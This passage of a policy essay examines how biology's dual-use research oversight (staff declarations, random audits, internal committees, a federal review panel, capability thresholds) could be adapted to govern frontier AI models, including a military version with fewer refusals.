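The form is only useful if staff recognize the risk. *Thorny Roses* (Kaffee, Arora and colleagues, 2023) surveyed people who work on language technology. Of the 48 who completed the survey, 77% considered dual use somewhat or very important to their research, but only 46% thought about it often or always. When asked how they prevented misuse, 31.8% said they did nothing. The survey dates from 2022, and most respondents were academics. Another 208 people started it without finishing, and those who finished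 may have cared more about the subject than the rest.

At Stanford, some early applicants named a risk and then argued that it was unlikely. The panel began requiring them to describe specific precautions as well. The company could add the same requirement to its form.

Some projects of concern would still go undeclared. Suppose the company starts 400 projects a year, including training runs, special versions and new tools, and 8 of them are of concern. Staff declare 6 of the 8, so 2 of the 394 negative declarations are wrong.

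The 2026 policy lets the federal panel audit up to 25% of negative declarations at random, which in this example is 98 or 99 projects. If the auditors recognize every dangerous project they examine, each of the 2 missed projects has a one-in-four chance of being found. On average the audit finds 0.5 of them, bringing the total caught to 6.5 out of 8. In most years it would find neither, since the chance of missing both is about 56% (0.75 × 0.75).

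The result depends heavily on how many projects staff declare:

| Declared by staff | Missed by staff | Found by the audit, on average | Total caught, out of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0 | 0 | 8 |
| 6 | 2 | 0.5 | 6.5 |
| 4 | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| 2 | 6 | 1.5 | 3.5 |
| 0 | 8 | 2 | 2 |

If staff declared a seventh project, the average total would rise to 7.25. To reach that average through the audit alone, the panel would have to examine 62.5% of the negative declarations, or about 246 projects. Better training and clearer definitions would probably cost less than an audit of that size.

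The figures are invented, and real auditors make mistakes. If they recognized only half of the dangerous projects they examined, the audit would find 0.25 on average instead of 0.5. The calculation also treats all eight projects as equally important. If one of the missed projects is the company's main model, a one-in-four chance of finding it is far too low. The panel would do better to check every major training run and every military-tuned version, then sample the rest at random.

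The government could add a penalty for false declarations to the defense contract. It tells agencies to include the 2026 policy's conditions in every award for life-sciences research, including "other transaction" agreements. The Pentagon used the same kind of agreement for its frontier AI contracts in 2025, so the legal form would not prevent it from adding the penalty, but it would have to want to do so.

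### The internal committee

The leading AI companies already have internal safety committees, so they could fairly easily meet the 2026 policy's minimum of five qualified members. The policy's rule against conflicts of interest would be harder to follow. Employees who own shares in the company benefit when a model sells, so the committee would need outside members.

For the general model, the committee could ask which customers should get the hacking abilities and how the company will check who they are. For the military version, it could ask whether the agency needs fewer refusals on every subject or only on a few, such as the analysis of malicious code. It could also recommend keeping the model on servers the company runs, much as a biology committee might suggest using a weakened strain.

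Reviewers would need some way to make a project team listen. Bernstein and colleagues suggest that companies could make other resources, such as permission to hire, conditional on a review. Computing time might work better, because no team can train a model without it.

The committee would have trouble judging the benefits of the military version. If the agency classifies the intended missions, most members cannot learn what the model is for. A few might have security clearances, but they could not explain their reasons to the others.

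The committee would also struggle to keep up if AI agents planned the experiments. *Hephaestus* (2026), a proposal for an AI system that does cybersecurity research, would build dual-use limits into the system for it to consider while planning. This could stop some dangerous work early, but the system would be judging its own projects, so the committee would still need activity logs like those Jimenez and colleagues suggest.

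### The federal panel

A single federal panel would have advantages for AI. It could compare models from different companies, and the 2026 policy already requires its panel to include experts in cybersecurity and national security.

An AI panel would have to work faster than biology's, which has 90 days to review a project. R&D World's *Why Washington wants a 30-day look at frontier AI before it ships* (2026) cites a tracker that put the median gap between a leading laboratory's frontier releases at 49 days in 2026, down from about 170 in 2023. If the panel waited for a finished model, the company might have a newer one before the review ended. The panel could instead start during training and use the last 30 days for final tests. That would match the policy's deadline for urgent cases and the length of the voluntary government preview that President Trump introduced in June 2026.

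A faster review would still give the panel no power over the company. In biology, the panel advises an agency that can withhold a grant, but the company funds its general model itself. The military version has a government funder, but the same agency asked for a model that refuses fewer requests, and under rules copied from biology it would also make the final decision.

Bloomfield and colleagues' plan for pathogen data suggests a way around this. They want Congress to create an independent board of experts in AI, biology, security, law and ethics, whose rules would apply to private companies as well as grant recipients. A similar board for frontier models could review both versions. The plan also includes a right of appeal, which would matter to AI companies too because the government restricted two of Anthropic's models in June 2026 without publishing its evidence.

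One proposal is that NIH could write the first rules if Congress is slow, as it did for genetic engineering in the 1970s. NIH could do that because so many biologists depended on its grants. No agency has similar influence over frontier AI companies. The Pentagon comes closest because it is a large customer, but it would be reviewing its own requests.

### Publication

Journals play only a small part in the release of a frontier model, so the rules on publication would have to cover the company giving customers access and handing over the weights, as well as publishing a paper. The military version counts as "published" in this sense when a copy reaches the agency's network, even if the public never hears of it.

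For the general model, the company could follow Grinbaum and Adomaitis and publish its test results at release. It could report that the model had broken into a well-defended network but not describe the flaws it used. This resembles the NSABB's first plan for the bird flu papers, but is more likely to work because the company can privately tell each software maker about the flaws in its own products.

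Some companies have kept their biosecurity tests secret because the questions themselves could be dangerous. Pannu and colleagues suggest a secure private system through which developers could share such tests with each other and their governments. IAPS's *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* proposes an early warning system for reporting dangerous abilities to the government. It would also give independent researchers a way to report them to developers. Both proposals would help people preparing defenses, but the public still couldn't check a company's claims.

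The agency could classify the results for the military version, so the contract would need to specify in advance how the company may warn other customers about a fault that both versions share. The contract could, for example, let the company disclose the fault without revealing how the military found it.

### The yearly check

The yearly check used in biology would be too slow for frontier models. At the pace R&D World reports, a company could release about seven frontier models between checks. The company would therefore have to repeat the check whenever it retrained a model, connected it to new tools or removed a safeguard.

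Google DeepMind's safety framework, as quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), combines the two approaches. The company promises to update the framework at least once a year, or sooner if it has good reason to think the framework is inadequate or staff are not following it, but the company assesses its own compliance.

The duty to stop work and report a danger within 24 hours would transfer well to AI training, because the company runs its own tests and could quickly report a worrying result to the committee and the panel.

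Once the military version is on a classified network that the company cannot monitor, the company's committee can no longer check it. Someone with a clearance would have to do the checking, preferably someone from outside the agency that uses the model.

Under the 2026 policy, a researcher must halt a project that the panel has reviewed if "the research or context changes" in a way that increases the risk. This rule could help with AI models, for which a change of context could include a new customer, a new mission or a move to a network where the company's filters no longer work. The policy does not define "context", so rules for AI would have to list the changes that count.

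### If every project is dual use

All of these steps depend on the company being able to separate a few risky projects from the rest. Kaffee and colleagues quote an earlier description of machine learning as "in most cases a general purpose or dual use technology". If that is right, the company would have to declare all 400 of its projects, and the panel would have no reason to read one before another.

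Stanford's experience partly supports this objection. Stanford HAI found a risk of deliberate misuse in 61% of the projects it reviewed. At that rate, the hypothetical company would have 244 such projects. But the Stanford panel read every proposal and asked for a further response from only 16 of the first 41. So a quick look at every project can work when projects are small and few. A federal panel that covered several companies would need a stricter way of choosing which projects to examine closely.

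One option is to begin a review when a model reaches a measured level of ability. *The "If-Then" Approach to AI Biosecurity* (2025) reports that the National Academies recommended a similar approach over blanket restrictions based on hypothetical risks. Companies already do something similar. Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview because of its capabilities. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *AI Is Changing Biological and Nuclear Risks; Governance Must Change Accordingly* reports that several companies added safeguards when they could not rule out that their models would help novices make chemical or biological weapons.

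Measuring what models can do addresses much of the objection, because tests can distinguish between two dual-use models when only one is able to break into a bank. Tests also make the review less dependent on honest declarations. If tests automatically flagged one of the two projects that staff missed in the earlier example, the average total caught would rise from 6.5 to 7.25.

Tests can still miss dangers that appear only when people combine systems. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026) warns that an AI agent and a biological design tool may together have abilities that neither shows when tested alone. And if the company removes a model's refusals without making it more capable, a test of its underlying ability may give the same score.

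The other option is to begin a review when the user changes. *Dial E for Ethical Enforcement* (Sahoo, Jain and colleagues, 2026) proposes giving institutions a protected right to veto the transfer or use of AI research. They would consider a veto in cases of credible military use, surveillance of marginalized groups or violations of international law. People whom the technology could harm would help decide.

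They support the idea with a simple mathematical model. With six organizations and the settings they chose, only about 13% of the responsibility for preventing harm is enforceable without a veto, compared with 100% when there is a veto. But they assumed the 100% figure, so the comparison is not evidence that a veto would work. A company that wants a defense contract would also have little reason to give outsiders a veto unless the law required it.

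Requiring review of every military sale would cover the agency's request on the day it arrived. It would also cover a chatbot that fills in travel forms, but not a criminal with an ordinary subscription. A better rule would consider both the user and the model's abilities. The panel would review a model when it crossed a capability threshold, and again when a customer was to receive it with fewer safeguards. In the hypothetical case, the panel would review the general model if it became good enough at hacking, and then review the military version separately. An army's travel chatbot would need no review if its model was below the threshold.

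Mass surveillance would need its own rule. An agency could search Americans' personal data using a model's ordinary ability to read and sort documents, which no test for dangerous abilities would flag. The review would therefore have to begin when the agency proposed that use, however weak the model.
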